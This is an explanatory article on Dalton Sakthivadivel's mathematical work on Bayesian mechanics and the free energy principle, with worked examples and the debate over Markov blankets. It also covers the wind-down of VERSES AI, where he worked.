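# Dalton Sakthivadivel on Bayesian mechanics, the free energy principle and ecosystems of intelligence

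## Sakthivadivel's career and the free energy principle

Dalton A. R. Sakthivadivel is a mathematician at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). Much of his published work concerns Bayesian mechanics, a mathematics of systems that look as if they make inferences about their surroundings. It rests on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s. Under this principle, an observer can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as minimising variational free energy, a measure of how badly a set of beliefs fits the evidence. From 2022 to 2025 Sakthivadivel also worked at VERSES, a company that hoped to build artificial intelligence on these ideas. In a 2022 white paper, he and nineteen co-authors proposed networks of people and machines with shared beliefs. The free energy principle is a weaker claim than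 its vocabulary suggests, which affects how far the mathematics supports that proposal.

### Career

According to *About and Contact Information*, Sakthivadivel holds a visiting position under the Einstein Chair, a mathematics professorship at CUNY, and was previously at Stony Brook University and MIT. He is broadly interested in topology, the study of the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, and in its appearances in algebra, analysis and arithmetic. His main research programme is statistical field theory away from equilibrium. A field has a value at every point of space, so a random field has infinitely many random quantities, and much of the difficulty lies in doing probability theory in that many dimensions.

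Bayesian mechanics is one part of Sakthivadivel's work. The talks at the bottom of his list in *Talks, Lectures, and Presentations* are about brain modelling in medicine and neuroscience's contributions to AI. The talks further up cover diffusion processes and statistical inference, then the free energy principle, which he presented to neurobiologists at University College London and to a group of programming theorists at the University of Strathclyde. He also wrote a three-part series on Bayesian mechanics, indexed in *Blog Posts*. The first and third parts explain papers he wrote alone, and the second explains a long paper with seven co-authors.

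Sakthivadivel was lead researcher in the theory group of the VERSES Research Lab, where he and Friston jointly supervised postdoctoral researchers. He gives his dates there as January 2022 to November 2025, but no reason for leaving. The job overlapped with his university work. On a joint paper from February 2023, he listed VERSES and three departments at Stony Brook as his affiliations.

### The company and its end

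VERSES AI was a publicly traded company that called its business "cognitive computing". CDO Magazine reported in *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist* (2023) that Friston had joined the company to direct its AI research. Active inference, his approach to modelling intelligent agents, was to be central to that research. In its June newsletter, VERSES (2025) reported the commercial launch of Genius, a platform meant to give businesses predictions and decisions under uncertainty. It also introduced AXIOM, an architecture it likened to a "digital brain".

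VERSES was already short of money by the autumn. On 3 November, VERSES (2025) announced that investors would put in a nominal C$14 million, at C$6.00 for one share and half a warrant, and that it was laying off or furloughing staff and deferring executives' salaries. In January the company cut its headcount by about half (VERSES, 2026). On 10 February the founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned from their posts and from the board for what VERSES (2026) described as personal reasons, and David Scott became interim chief executive. Both founders had co-written the 2022 white paper.

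Scott spent four months looking for new funds, a merger or a buyer for the company's assets, but closed no deal. On 18 June VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development. The board cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of the product and the time it would take to earn revenue. It also accepted Friston's resignation. The president and the chief technology officer left too, after disagreements with the board over issues including unpaid wages. Cboe Canada, where the shares traded, suspended them at the close of the next day and opened a 90-day review of the listing. Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) gives the last price as C$0.38.

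The collapse means that the company most closely tied to the white paper no longer works on the paper's programme. It doesn't count against the mathematics, since the only item on the board's list related to engineering is the state of the product, and the announcement gives no technical detail about it.

### Surprisal, generative models and beliefs

Friston first proposed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain. From the 2010s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers developed it into a general principle about physical "things" and applied it to immune responses, the growth of bodily form and the spread of information on social networks. The general version divides the states of the world into internal states (μ), external states (η) and the blanket states (b) on the boundary between them. The blanket states must form a Markov blanket, which means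 that the internal and external states are statistically independent once the blanket states are known. Critics dispute how often real systems have a Markov blanket.

Suppose someone looks at the ground in the morning and wonders whether it rained overnight. Rain is the hidden cause η, and the state of the ground is the observation b. Suppose also that the probability of rain on any night is 0.3, and that the ground is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 without it, perhaps because of a sprinkler. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.27 for rain and wet ground, 0.03 for rain and dry ground, 0.14 for no rain and wet ground, and 0.56 for no rain and dry ground. Together, these four probabilities are a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce.

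The model gives wet ground a probability of 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. The surprisal of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, and doesn't depend on whether anyone feels surprised. Wet ground has a surprisal of −ln 0.41, or 0.892, and dry ground, which is more likely, has a surprisal of 0.528. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero. Surprisal always depends on the model, so a model of a desert would give wet ground a much higher surprisal.

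In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) use "belief" only for a probability distribution, not in the everyday sense of a proposition that someone holds true. In the example, a belief is a pair of probabilities, one for rain and one for no rain, that add up to one. Once the ground turns out to be wet, Bayes' rule gives the correct pair. The probability of rain becomes 0.27/0.41, or 0.659, and the revised distribution is called the posterior.

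### Variational free energy

Finding the posterior meant dividing by the total probability of the observation, which in turn meant adding up every way in which the observation could have come about. With two possible causes that is trivial. With thousands of interacting causes it is usually out of reach, and statisticians work instead with a trial belief q(η), which they adjust until it fits. Variational free energy is the score they use:

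F = KL[q(η) || p(η|b)] − ln p(b)

The last term is the surprisal of the observation. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trial belief q is from the posterior p(η|b). It is the average of ln(q/p) over all possible causes, weighted by q.

Free energy is never less than surprisal, because the divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for any positive x. Setting x = p/q, multiplying by q and summing over all causes shows that the sum of q ln(p/q) is at most the sum of p minus the sum of q, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The sum of q ln(p/q) is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q and p agree everywhere.

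For the wet ground, four different beliefs score as follows, with each figure rounded separately.

| Belief in rain | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (the starting probability, unrevised) | 0.267 | 1.158 |
| 0.500 | 0.053 | 0.945 |
| 0.659 (the posterior) | 0 | 0.892 |
| 0.900 | 0.158 | 1.050 |

A 50/50 belief has a free energy of 0.945, and moving to the correct posterior lowers it to 0.892, which is the surprisal. An overconfident belief also has a free energy above the surprisal, as the last row shows.

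The formula contains the posterior, which is the unknown, but it can be rewritten without it. The posterior times p(b) is the joint probability p(η, b), so F is also the average, under q, of ln q(η) − ln p(η, b). Computing this average requires only the trial belief q and the generative model. F can therefore be minimized without knowing the posterior or the surprisal. If the family of trial beliefs includes the posterior, then at the minimum q equals the posterior and F equals the surprisal. In machine learning, −F is called the evidence lower bound.

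### Active inference

Adjusting the belief can only remove the divergence, so with wet ground outside, no belief scores below 0.892. A lower score requires acting to change the observation.

Active inference is a way to model or build agents that choose both their beliefs and their actions by minimising free energy. Perception makes the agent more like the world, while through action, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "the world becomes more like the agent". The probabilities in the agent's generative model therefore act as both forecasts and targets. A fish's model gives high probability to being in water, so a fish on land has high surprisal, which it lowers by thrashing back towards the water. Low surprisal means that the model gave the observation a high probability, so this behaviour also gathers evidence for the agent's own model, which the literature calls self-evidencing.

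In the rain example, an agent with that model could mop the ground dry and cut its surprisal from 0.892 to 0.528. Bayes' rule would then give rain a probability of 0.03/0.59, about 0.05, although mopping has no effect on whether it rained last night. This error occurs because the model omits mopping as a cause of dry ground. An agent that acts needs a generative model that includes its own actions, and its behavior depends heavily on what its designers put in that model.

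### The "as if" reading

The person in the example can be replaced by a dial with a moisture sensor, whose needle points to a number q between 0 and 1. When the sensor is wet, the needle moves at a speed equal to minus the slope of F. For this model the slope is ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln(27/14), which is negative below 0.659 and positive above it, so the needle drifts to 0.659 from any starting point and stays there. An engineer could explain this movement through springs and currents, and a statistician could explain it as inference about rain. Both accounts predict the same motion, although the dial has no beliefs about the weather.

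Somebody designed the dial to behave like this. The free energy principle is the much wider claim that a similar description is available for any system with the right kind of boundary. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston give a short version of the argument in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025). They consider a system with a Markov blanket and a steady state, meaning a long-run distribution over states that no longer changes. Near its most probable configuration, the system's internal state drifts down the slope of surprisal while random noise perturbs it. (Surprisal here is −ln p(μ, b), because they count the improbability of the internal state along with that of the boundary.) They point out that this is a mathematical fact that holds with or without the free energy principle. They then read the internal state as encoding a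 belief about the outside, and add to the surprisal the divergence between that belief and the posterior, which they stipulate to be zero. Free energy then equals surprisal, so the same drift counts as descent on free energy, and therefore as inference.

The added term does not change the predicted motion, and the three authors concede that the move is "seemingly vacuous". They argue that it offers convenience and insight, since a modeller can follow the slope of one function instead of tracking a complicated two-way coupling between a system and its environment. They describe the inference as a "useful explanatory fiction" and compare it with ordinary mechanics, where a body follows its trajectory without calculating it. In the abstracts of talks, Sakthivadivel likewise sets out to show that interacting random processes of a certain kind "look as if they minimise variational free energy".

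Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston were answering critics, including Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, who held that users of the principle mistake a feature of the scientist's model for a feature of the thing. They reply in part that the generative model is the scientist's description of how inside, boundary and outside depend on one another, and is not itself inside the system. The internal states encode only the belief q. The wider literature often blurs this distinction. Ramstead and colleagues concede that placing the generative model in the brain would arguably be the very mistake the critics allege. Their reply works for the principle as they state it, but does not cover everyone who uses it. They note that some hold stronger positions. Alex Kiefer, another signatory of the 2022 white paper, has defended the view that physical systems literally perform inference.

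On the modest reading, the principle fits every system with a suitable boundary, so it rules out no behaviour of such a system. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experiments can no more refute it than they can refute calculus. They can test a generative model built using the principle for a particular culture of neurons or robot. The encyclopedia's examples of "things" in the required sense include rocks, trees and societies, so minimising free energy is no evidence that a system is intelligent.

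## Bayesian mechanics and its equivalence with maximum entropy

A principle can be useful even if it applies to rocks as well as brains. In classical mechanics, the principle of least action applies to every pendulum and planet, but it predicts nothing about a particular one until a physicist writes down the energies involved and derives an equation of motion. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which first appeared in May 2022 with Maxwell Ramstead and Sakthivadivel as equal first authors, gives the free energy principle the same role. The modeller supplies a generative model, and the principle turns it into equations of motion for a system's states and for the beliefs they encode. A blog post on the paper, *A Working Definition of Bayesian Mechanics (Bayesian Mechanics II)* (2022), describes Bayesian mechanics as a consequence of minimising surprisal, just as classical mechanics is a consequence of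 the principle of least action.

The eight authors distinguish three uses of the principle: mode-matching, mode-tracking and path-tracking. A mode is the most probable value of a quantity. In mode-matching, the system has a steady state, and its most probable internal state corresponds to the most probable external state, as with a thermometer in a cellar at constant temperature. In mode-tracking, the most probable states change over time but still correspond, as when a thermometer is left outdoors from morning to afternoon. Path-tracking compares whole trajectories, so it needs no steady state. For example, a goalkeeper's movements over two seconds correspond to the flight of the ball, although neither settles into a long-run distribution.

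Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and their co-authors also discuss a duality between the free energy principle and the maximum entropy principle. Sakthivadivel had worked out the duality alone a month earlier, mainly for mode-matching.

### Maximum entropy with two states

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that statistical mechanics is a form of inference from incomplete knowledge. Under his maximum entropy principle, a modeller chooses the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the known constraints. Entropy measures this spread as the average surprisal of the distribution's own outcomes, which is minus the sum of q ln q over the outcome probabilities q.

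Take a system with two states and a quantity J that equals 0 in one state and 1 in the other. With no constraint, entropy is highest for an even split, where J averages 0.5. Now suppose that measurements put the average at 0.25. The general solution to such problems is

p = exp(−λJ)/Z

where λ is a number that the required average determines, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Here λ is ln 3. The two states get weights of 1 and 1/3, Z is 4/3, and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. (With only two states, the average settles the answer by itself. With three or more, many distributions share the same average, and the principle has a real choice to make.)

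The same problem can be stated as one of minimising a free energy:

F(q) = λ × (average of J under q) − (entropy of q)

The solution above implies that λJ = −ln p − ln Z in each state. Substituting this into F gives KL[q || p] − ln Z, and since the divergence is never negative, F is lowest when q equals p. The figures for three distributions follow, each rounded separately.

| Probabilities | Entropy | λ × average J | Free energy | Divergence from the optimum |
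|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.275 | −0.288 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.110 | −0.215 | 0.072 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.549 | −0.144 | 0.144 |

The even split has the highest entropy, but its average J is too high for it to minimize free energy. Its free energy exceeds the minimum by 0.144, which equals its divergence from the optimum.

Variational free energy is the case where J is a surprisal. In the wet-ground example, J is minus the logarithm of the joint probability of each cause and the observation, and λ is 1. The weights exp(−J) are then the joint probabilities, 0.27 for rain and 0.14 for no rain. Dividing each by their sum gives the Bayesian posterior again, with rain at 0.659, and the minimum of F is 0.892, the surprisal of wet ground.

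Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics*, proves the general version of this and calls it "a bit trivial", since it amounts to changing a sign and maximising instead of minimising. The equivalence depends on λ being exactly 1, and the April 2022 version of the paper makes a mistake here. One proposition requires the average surprisal of the external states, given the internal and boundary states, to equal the surprisal of those internal and boundary states. In the wet-ground example, that average would have to be 0.892, and the only belief with that average gives rain a probability of 0.28. The posterior's average is 0.642, which is its own entropy. A modeller can repair the proposition by fixing λ at 1, but cannot choose the right average without already knowing something about the posterior, so maximum entropy is not an easier way to find it.

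### From beliefs to constraints

The entropy discussed so far is that of a belief about the surroundings. The more ambitious part of the paper concerns the system's own states and relies on a map, σ, from average internal states to average external states.

Sakthivadivel's example is a stone on a beach. Suppose that in full sun its interior averages 30°C and the air 25°C, and that in the night breeze they average 12°C and 10°C. The map σ takes 30 to 25 and 12 to 10. It goes back from the interior temperature to the condition at the stone's surface, then forward from that condition to the air temperature. Anyone who knew σ could use a thermometer inside the stone to find the average air temperature. In this sense the stone's internal state encodes a belief about its surroundings. Theorem 4.1 generalises the idea. Given the conditions at the boundary, a self-evidencing system's average internal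 state encodes roughly the belief about its surroundings that Bayes' rule would give, and it does so by minimising variational free energy.

The inverse map takes 25 to 30, so the stone's interior is constrained to average 30°C when the air averages 25°C. Theorem 4.2 maximises the entropy of the internal states under this constraint. An observer can then ask which states the stone is likely to occupy, given the beach and whatever makes it a stone, without needing to ask what the stone believes about the beach.

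Both theorems need σ to be one-to-one, as Sakthivadivel acknowledges. If the interior also warmed to 30°C on a still, cloudy afternoon when the air was at 28°C, the interior temperature would no longer identify the air temperature.

Theorem 4.2 has a further problem as worded, because it requires the average surprisal to equal the average internal state that σ assigns to the surroundings. For the stone in the sun, the surprisal would be 30 in Celsius and 86 in Fahrenheit, but changing the unit should shift it by only ln 1.8, about 0.59. A later remark in the paper points to a better version, in which the constraint penalises the squared distance from the intended average. Maximum entropy then gives a bell curve centred on 30°C, and surprisal rises with distance from the centre. The constraint is still linked to the surroundings, but the average surprisal no longer has to equal the average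 internal state.

Sakthivadivel calls the constraints that define a thing its "ontological potential". For a human body, they include limits on energy, fluids and waste. A flame needs a temperature above the ignition point, oxygen and certain chemical reactions. A stone has to stay below its melting point. If the day becomes hot enough to melt it, the conditions at its boundary become highly surprising under the old model, and the modeller needs a new one. If a hammer crushes the stone, each grain becomes a system with its own boundary and constraints.

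Sakthivadivel reserves the term "self-evidencing" for systems that act to stay within their constraints. A stone provides evidence of its own existence merely by existing, but it cannot soften itself to survive a hammer blow. He also notes that the two kinds of system look the same from the environment's side as long as nothing disturbs them. The maximum entropy distribution describes where a system tends to be, regardless of what keeps it there.

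The stone matters partly because examples are scarce. *Classical Physics for the Bayesian Mechanic (Bayesian Mechanics III)* (2022) concedes that Bayesian mechanics gives the impression of lacking examples, but says this "isn't quite true". The post summarises *A Worked Example of the Bayesian Mechanics of Classical Objects* (Sakthivadivel, June 2022), which derives a mechanics for ordinary physical objects and sketches a connection to chaos.

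### Constraints as a gauge field

The paper's geometry borrows from gauge theory, the branch of physics that deals with free choices in a description. Heights on a map are measured from a zero level, and two countries can choose different zero levels without changing the terrain. If the zero level varies from place to place, a surveyor needs a rule for comparing heights at neighbouring points. A gauge field supplies that rule, and parallel transport means carrying a quantity from point to point by following it.

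In Sakthivadivel's construction, the quantity is probability and the rule comes from the constraint. With λ absorbed into J, a small step that raises J by 0.01 lowers the probability by about one per cent. These steps compound, so the probability ends up proportional to exp(−J), which is again the maximum entropy solution. If J rises by ln 3 in total, the probability falls to a third, as it does between the two states in the table's first row.

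This also describes how a system moves. If we picture the probabilities as a hill over the possible states, with its peak at the most probable one, any movement splits into a part that goes up or down the slope and a part that circles at constant height. Sakthivadivel identifies the climb towards the peak with approximate Bayesian inference. The circling lets the system explore equally probable states. It disappears in a stone under constant weather, and the stone's interior settles at its expected temperature.

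The hill alone does not determine the motion, though. Sakthivadivel points out that many different flows can have the same steady state, that the speed of circling is arbitrary, and that the theorem does not prove that a system moves toward the peak.

*Approximate Bayesian inference as a gauge theory* (2017) had already applied gauge theory to the brain, treating prediction errors as local forces that gauge fields compensate for. Sakthivadivel attaches the field to the constraints, so his version applies to objects without brains. It is still closer to an analogy than to a physical gauge theory. Changing J generally changes the probabilities, whereas a change of gauge in electromagnetism leaves every measurement unchanged. A field that is everywhere the slope of a single function also has zero curvature, and in electromagnetism curvature deflects charged particles. Sakthivadivel claims only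 that the two theories share a mathematical structure, and he doesn't expect all the physics to carry over.

### Limits and novelty

Sakthivadivel concludes that at least "a slightly simplified version" of the free energy principle is mathematically sound. The simplifications are considerable, since his theorems cover only stationary distributions over states. He leaves paths to future work, where a modeller would maximise the entropy of whole trajectories.

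Living things are difficult to model this way because they consume energy to stay away from equilibrium. Sakthivadivel handles some of these cases with an "effective equilibrium", which averages out the underlying energy flows and keeps only the steady state they maintain. He warns that this is informative only near equilibrium, where the flows are small enough to neglect. He also expects such models of lifelike systems to be coarse and perhaps not very informative.

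The maximum entropy description also leaves out how agents choose actions, as Sakthivadivel stresses. It gives only the probability that a system is in some state. The results therefore support the inferential half of active inference much more than the half that concerns behaviour, and they give engineers no method for selecting an agent's next action.

One of Sakthivadivel's stated aims is to show that the free energy principle holds whenever maximum entropy holds under a particular constraint. He thinks this demystifies the principle and gives it a firm foundation. It also raises the question of what the free energy principle adds to Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy.

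The principle yields few predictions by itself. Any distribution that gives every state a positive probability is a maximum entropy distribution for some constraint, since one can always set J equal to minus the logarithm of that distribution. In the two-state example, replacing ln 3 with ln 9 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A modeller who picks the constraint after seeing the data can therefore fit any such distribution. To make a prediction that could be wrong, the modeller has to choose J in advance, on physical or biological grounds. Sakthivadivel accepts this when he writes that the principle "has nothing special to say about any particular system being modelled".

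The map σ is the more distinctive contribution because it ties the constraints on a system to the state of its surroundings, which plain maximum entropy does not require. The theorems assume or establish that such a map exists but do not supply its values. For the stone, those values come from the physics of heat flow. Once the values are known, the duality lets researchers describe the same system as having beliefs or as being constrained, and use whichever mathematics is easier. Known results about random diffusion, for example, then apply directly to the free energy principle. This clarifies a theory whose mathematics critics had questioned, but does not extend what it can predict.

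### The map and the territory

Some critics object less to the mathematics than to what its users infer from it. Physicists can describe a cooling stone with the heat equation without implying that the stone solves equations. The critics argue that inference is likewise part of the scientist's model, not of the system it describes. Thomas van Es made this criticism of the free energy principle, as did Bruineberg and colleagues, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright had earlier made a general version of it about physics.

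Ramstead and colleagues separate the generative model from the encoded belief. They also reply that some parts of the territory act like maps, and that the principle describes those parts. The stone's interior varies with the air temperature whether or not anyone observes it, and a scientist can model that relation without supposing that the stone reasons.

They also trace the confusion to two sources. The first is the Helmholtz machine, a neural network from the 1990s whose connection weights encode both a generative model and a recognition model, which infers causes from data. Much of the later literature assumed that brains do the same under the free energy principle. The second is the term "generative process", which programmers use for the equations that describe the surroundings in a simulation. Some texts treat these equations as the real world, but Ramstead and colleagues point out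 that they too are part of the scientist's model.

The argument has become more modest. The earlier paper, *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022), called the free energy principle "uniquely, the ideal model of generic systems in statistical physics". The later paper claims "certain advantages" over describing the coupled motions directly, and grants that users can still mistake the model for the system it describes. This position is sensible, and it answers the charge that the mathematics itself forces the mistake.

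If inference is only a convenient description, however, the case for it has to rest on convenience, and for a stone the heat equation is simpler. The three authors argue that internal states are unobservable by construction, so modellers may describe them in any way that the observable evidence supports. But the inferential description and the ordinary physical one predict the same motion, so observations at the boundary cannot favour either. One can measure the temperature inside a stone by drilling a hole and inserting a thermometer, but that would not show whether the temperature is a belief.

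The paper still makes a very broad claim, that any modelling process consistent with the laws of physics must conform to the free energy principle, which therefore limits what can count as a map. It compares this with Wittgenstein's attempt to set the limits of meaningful language. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a stone qualifies as behaving like a map, so conforming to the principle cannot be what separates a stone from a map that somebody uses.

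Sakthivadivel (2026) continued to work on the question in *When does a dynamical system implement a statistical inference?*, a talk on 2 June 2026 about physical systems that are not digital computers but from which one can extract an "implicit, intrinsic computation". An intrinsic computation would belong to the system itself, which is a stronger idea than treating the computation as a useful fiction.

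## The boundary between a system and its surroundings

Before anyone can ask whether a computation belongs to a system, they have to say where the system ends. The free energy principle draws that line with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states b that, once known, make the internal states μ uninformative about the external states η:

p(η | b, μ) = p(η | b)

If the surface of the stone on the beach is a Markov blanket, someone who has measured the surface temperature learns nothing more about the air by also measuring the temperature inside the stone.

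The theory relies on this condition to separate a thing from everything else and to make the boundary the only relevant evidence about the outside. The internal states encode a belief about the outside, and free energy compares that belief with the posterior given b, p(η | b). If the internal states carried further information about the outside, an observer who knew both b and μ would need the posterior p(η | b, μ) instead, and a belief that matched p(η | b) would no longer be the best available.

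Sparse coupling, in which the inside and the outside influence each other only through the boundary, doesn't guarantee a blanket, although Friston suggested in 2013 that one arises naturally from it. Suppose that the boundary state b is a fresh coin toss every second, and that the internal state μ and the external state η each copy the toss from the second before. μ and η never affect each other, but they always match. The current toss gives no clue to the previous one, so an observer who knows b can still learn η exactly by looking at μ. A large stone may have the same problem. An hour after sunset, its core and the sand beneath it are still warm from the afternoon, although a breeze has already cooled its surface.

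### Tests on linear systems

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues looked for blankets in some of the simplest systems that could have them. Each variable drifts back towards a resting value and fluctuates randomly, and some of the others give it small pushes in proportion to how far they are from their own resting values. The boundary consists of sensory states (s), which respond to the outside, and active states (a), which respond to the inside. The inside and outside don't influence each other directly.

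To a first approximation, where only the pushes themselves count and not their products, these systems have Markov blankets. At the next level of accuracy most of them do not. With one variable of each kind, the correlation that remains between inside and outside at a fixed boundary is roughly

(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)/4

where C_ηs is the strength with which the sensory state pushes the external state, and so on. Each product describes one boundary state pushing both sides, just as the coin does. If all four pushes are a tenth as strong as a variable's tendency to return to rest, the leftover correlation is about 0.005. At three tenths it is about 0.045.

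The leak disappears if the two variables in every pair influence each other equally. The derivation of the free energy principle also requires that the circling part of the motion not link the inside, boundary and outside, and Aguilera and colleagues found that this too requires symmetric interactions. They consider such symmetry unlikely in living things, which exchange energy and matter unevenly with their environment.

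The four critics also found that free energy can be a poor guide to behaviour even where the structural conditions hold. In a simulation with six variables, they compared the most likely external state with a curve that followed the average motion for each boundary state. The theory ties this average motion to free energy. The curve drifted in a random walk, but the most likely external state did not. A second simulation, with a hundredth of the noise and an agent that only observed its environment, gave a similar result. Averaging over all the systems that share a boundary state discards the path each one took to reach it. The critics compare this with evolution, where even if the organisms in a population maximise fitness on average, that is little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

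Three of the four critics, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, also co-wrote the 2022 white paper. Aguilera and Buckley continued the work with Ángel Poc-López and Conor Heins in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), which reports that sparse connections do not guarantee blankets in two standard nonlinear models either. One is a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, simple chaotic models derived from the physics of convection. The other is a nonequilibrium Ising model, a network of units that flip between two values, influenced by their neighbours.

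### The replies

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, and worked out when it does. Their condition uses two tables of numbers, Q and H. Q describes how the circling motion links each pair of variables. H describes how the slope of surprisal in one variable changes with another, and for bell-curve distributions a zero in H means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. If internal variable j has no direct effect on external variable i, the two are conditionally independent exactly when

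Σ Q_it H_tj = 0

where t runs over every variable except i. Each term is a two-step route from i to j, through circling and then through statistical dependence. The routes can cancel, but nothing in the wiring alone forces them to.

Sakthivadivel co-wrote one reply and wrote another alone. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept the critics' calculations but deny that they undermine the principle. They attribute part of the problem to poorly chosen notation in an earlier paper, which seemed to equate the average of a system's motion with the motion of its average. They argue that the principle needs only the average of the motion, and add that the principle does not settle whether systems minimise free energy or merely tend towards a minimum. Aguilera and colleagues had already considered the weaker reading and objected that it is uninformative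 about how a system behaves. The reply corrects a mathematical error in the theory but does not answer that objection.

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel replies that the critique is mathematically correct but not fatal. On average a linear system settles to a fixed point, so it can match the most probable state of its surroundings but has nothing to track. He writes that the principle reveals little about such systems "because linear systems are not interesting". He conjectures that it will do better with nonlinear systems if modellers assign probabilities to whole paths instead of states. This is a reasonable research plan, but it narrows a principle that its proponents had applied to things in general. His main example two months earlier was a stone, which cools in a nearly linear way and so would be among the systems the principle reveals little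 about.

### Weak Markov blankets

Friston and colleagues had meanwhile proposed the sparse coupling conjecture, which holds that in sufficiently complex systems with many variables, two variables are conditionally independent if at least one of them does not directly influence the other. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, set out to prove a relaxed version. He does not think perfect separation is desirable in a model of living things, because they eat and excrete. He calls Heins and Da Costa's sum the blanket index. A strict Markov blanket needs an index of exactly zero for every pair of internal and external variables, whereas a weak one only needs the index to be small.

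The blanket index is an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists of numbers. When two long lists are unrelated, positive and negative products largely cancel. Suppose that every entry in both lists is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each product is then nonzero with probability 4/9 and is as likely to be −1 as 1, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of 4/9. In a system of n variables the index has n − 1 terms, so its largest possible value is n − 1. If the terms are independent, its standard deviation is (2/3)√(n − 1).

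Sakthivadivel's theorem covers more general entries. If the terms are independent, have mean zero and never exceed a fixed size, the probability that the index is more than a fraction ε of its maximum is below 2 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2). The last column of the table gives this bound for ε = 0.1.

| Terms in the index | Typical size (standard deviation) | Typical size divided by number of terms | Bound on the chance of exceeding a tenth of the maximum |
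|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.067 | 1.2 (no information) |
| 1,000 | 21 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 0.0067 | below 10⁻²¹ |

The theorem depends on the assumption that the terms average to zero. Sakthivadivel argues on physical grounds that a thing that persists must change more slowly than its fast exchanges with the environment, so most of those exchanges should average out over the slower timescale. He grants that his assumptions describe "a more particular class of complex systems" than physical systems in general.

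The table also shows that the index itself grows, though more slowly than its maximum, and Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the separation he has proved is relative. The growth matters because in Heins and Da Costa's formula, the entry of H that links the pair equals the undivided sum, up to sign, divided by the strength of the noise. Dividing by the number of terms makes the index look small without making the two variables any more independent. They could still be nearly independent if other entries of H were large enough, but the theorem does not establish that.

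It also treats variables in pairs, while a blanket has to separate the whole inside from the whole outside. With the boundary fixed, 10,000 internal variables could each have a correlation of only 0.01 with the same external variable, so that every pair looks almost independent. But if their errors are independent, the internal variables together account for half of the variance that the boundary leaves unexplained. An observer could then predict the outside much better from the inside than from the boundary, and it would be hard to say that the internal states had inferred it through the boundary alone.

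The extension to nonlinear systems, the conjecture's real target, has a more basic problem. As printed in the August 2022 version, its main inequality bounds the probability that a quantity is both greater than Φ′ + ε and less than Φ′ − ε, which is impossible for any positive ε. The intended event was presumably that the index differs from Φ′, a correction for the nonlinearity, by more than ε. Even with that fix, large corrections remain a problem, because an index that clusters around zero will be close to Φ′ only if Φ′ is also close to zero.

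Heins and Da Costa offer a more promising argument, that most entries of Q and H are exactly zero because most variables interact with only a few others. If two lists of 10,000 entries each have five nonzero entries in random places, the chance that none of them line up is about 99.75 per cent, and then the index is exactly zero. The argument's weakness is that it assumes random placement. In a cell, an external and an internal variable on either side of the same patch of membrane share neighbours, so their nonzero entries are likely to coincide, and such pairs also have the most dependence for a blanket to screen off.

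Sakthivadivel has described weak blankets as "almost tautological". His paper sums up the result similarly, stating that whatever is largely separate from its environment can, in a loose sense, be distinguished from it. He means this as reassurance that blankets are not exotic. But if nearly everything has a weak blanket, a modeller still has to measure how much influence crosses each boundary. In the linear systems with pushes of 0.1, very little does, because the pushes are weak.

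### Boundaries over whole histories

The coin example fails because a blanket at one instant leaves out memory. An observer who knew the whole sequence of tosses would know what the internal and external states had copied, so looking at one would reveal nothing more about the other. *The Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Markov Interacting Particles* (Sakthivadivel, 16 July 2026) defines the boundary by requiring the histories of the inside and the outside to be independent of each other, given the complete history of the boundary. Sakthivadivel calls this a path space Markov boundary. The paper cites none of Friston's work.

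One of its theorems shows when the inside and outside are independent given the boundary's complete history. The sparse coupling conjecture was supposed to establish their independence given the boundary's state at a single instant. The theorem assumes that the sensors respond to the outside but not directly to the inside, that the actuators respond to the inside but not directly to the outside, and that every part has its own independent noise. If the inside and outside also start out independent given the boundary, the separation is exact, because the probability of a complete history is a product of factors, none of which involves both the inside and the outside once the boundary's history is fixed. The theorem requires neither many variables nor weak interactions, and its wiring is close to that of the loops in which Aguilera and colleagues found that the inside and outside could remain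 dependent given the boundary.

The separation can still fail if a hidden common cause affects both sides, or if part of the boundary responds to both sides at once. For example, if a boundary state records only the sum of an inner and an outer push, an observer who knows the sum and the inner push can work out the outer one. Sakthivadivel also proves that a boundary over histories does not guarantee one at each instant, since different histories can end in the same present state, as with the coin.

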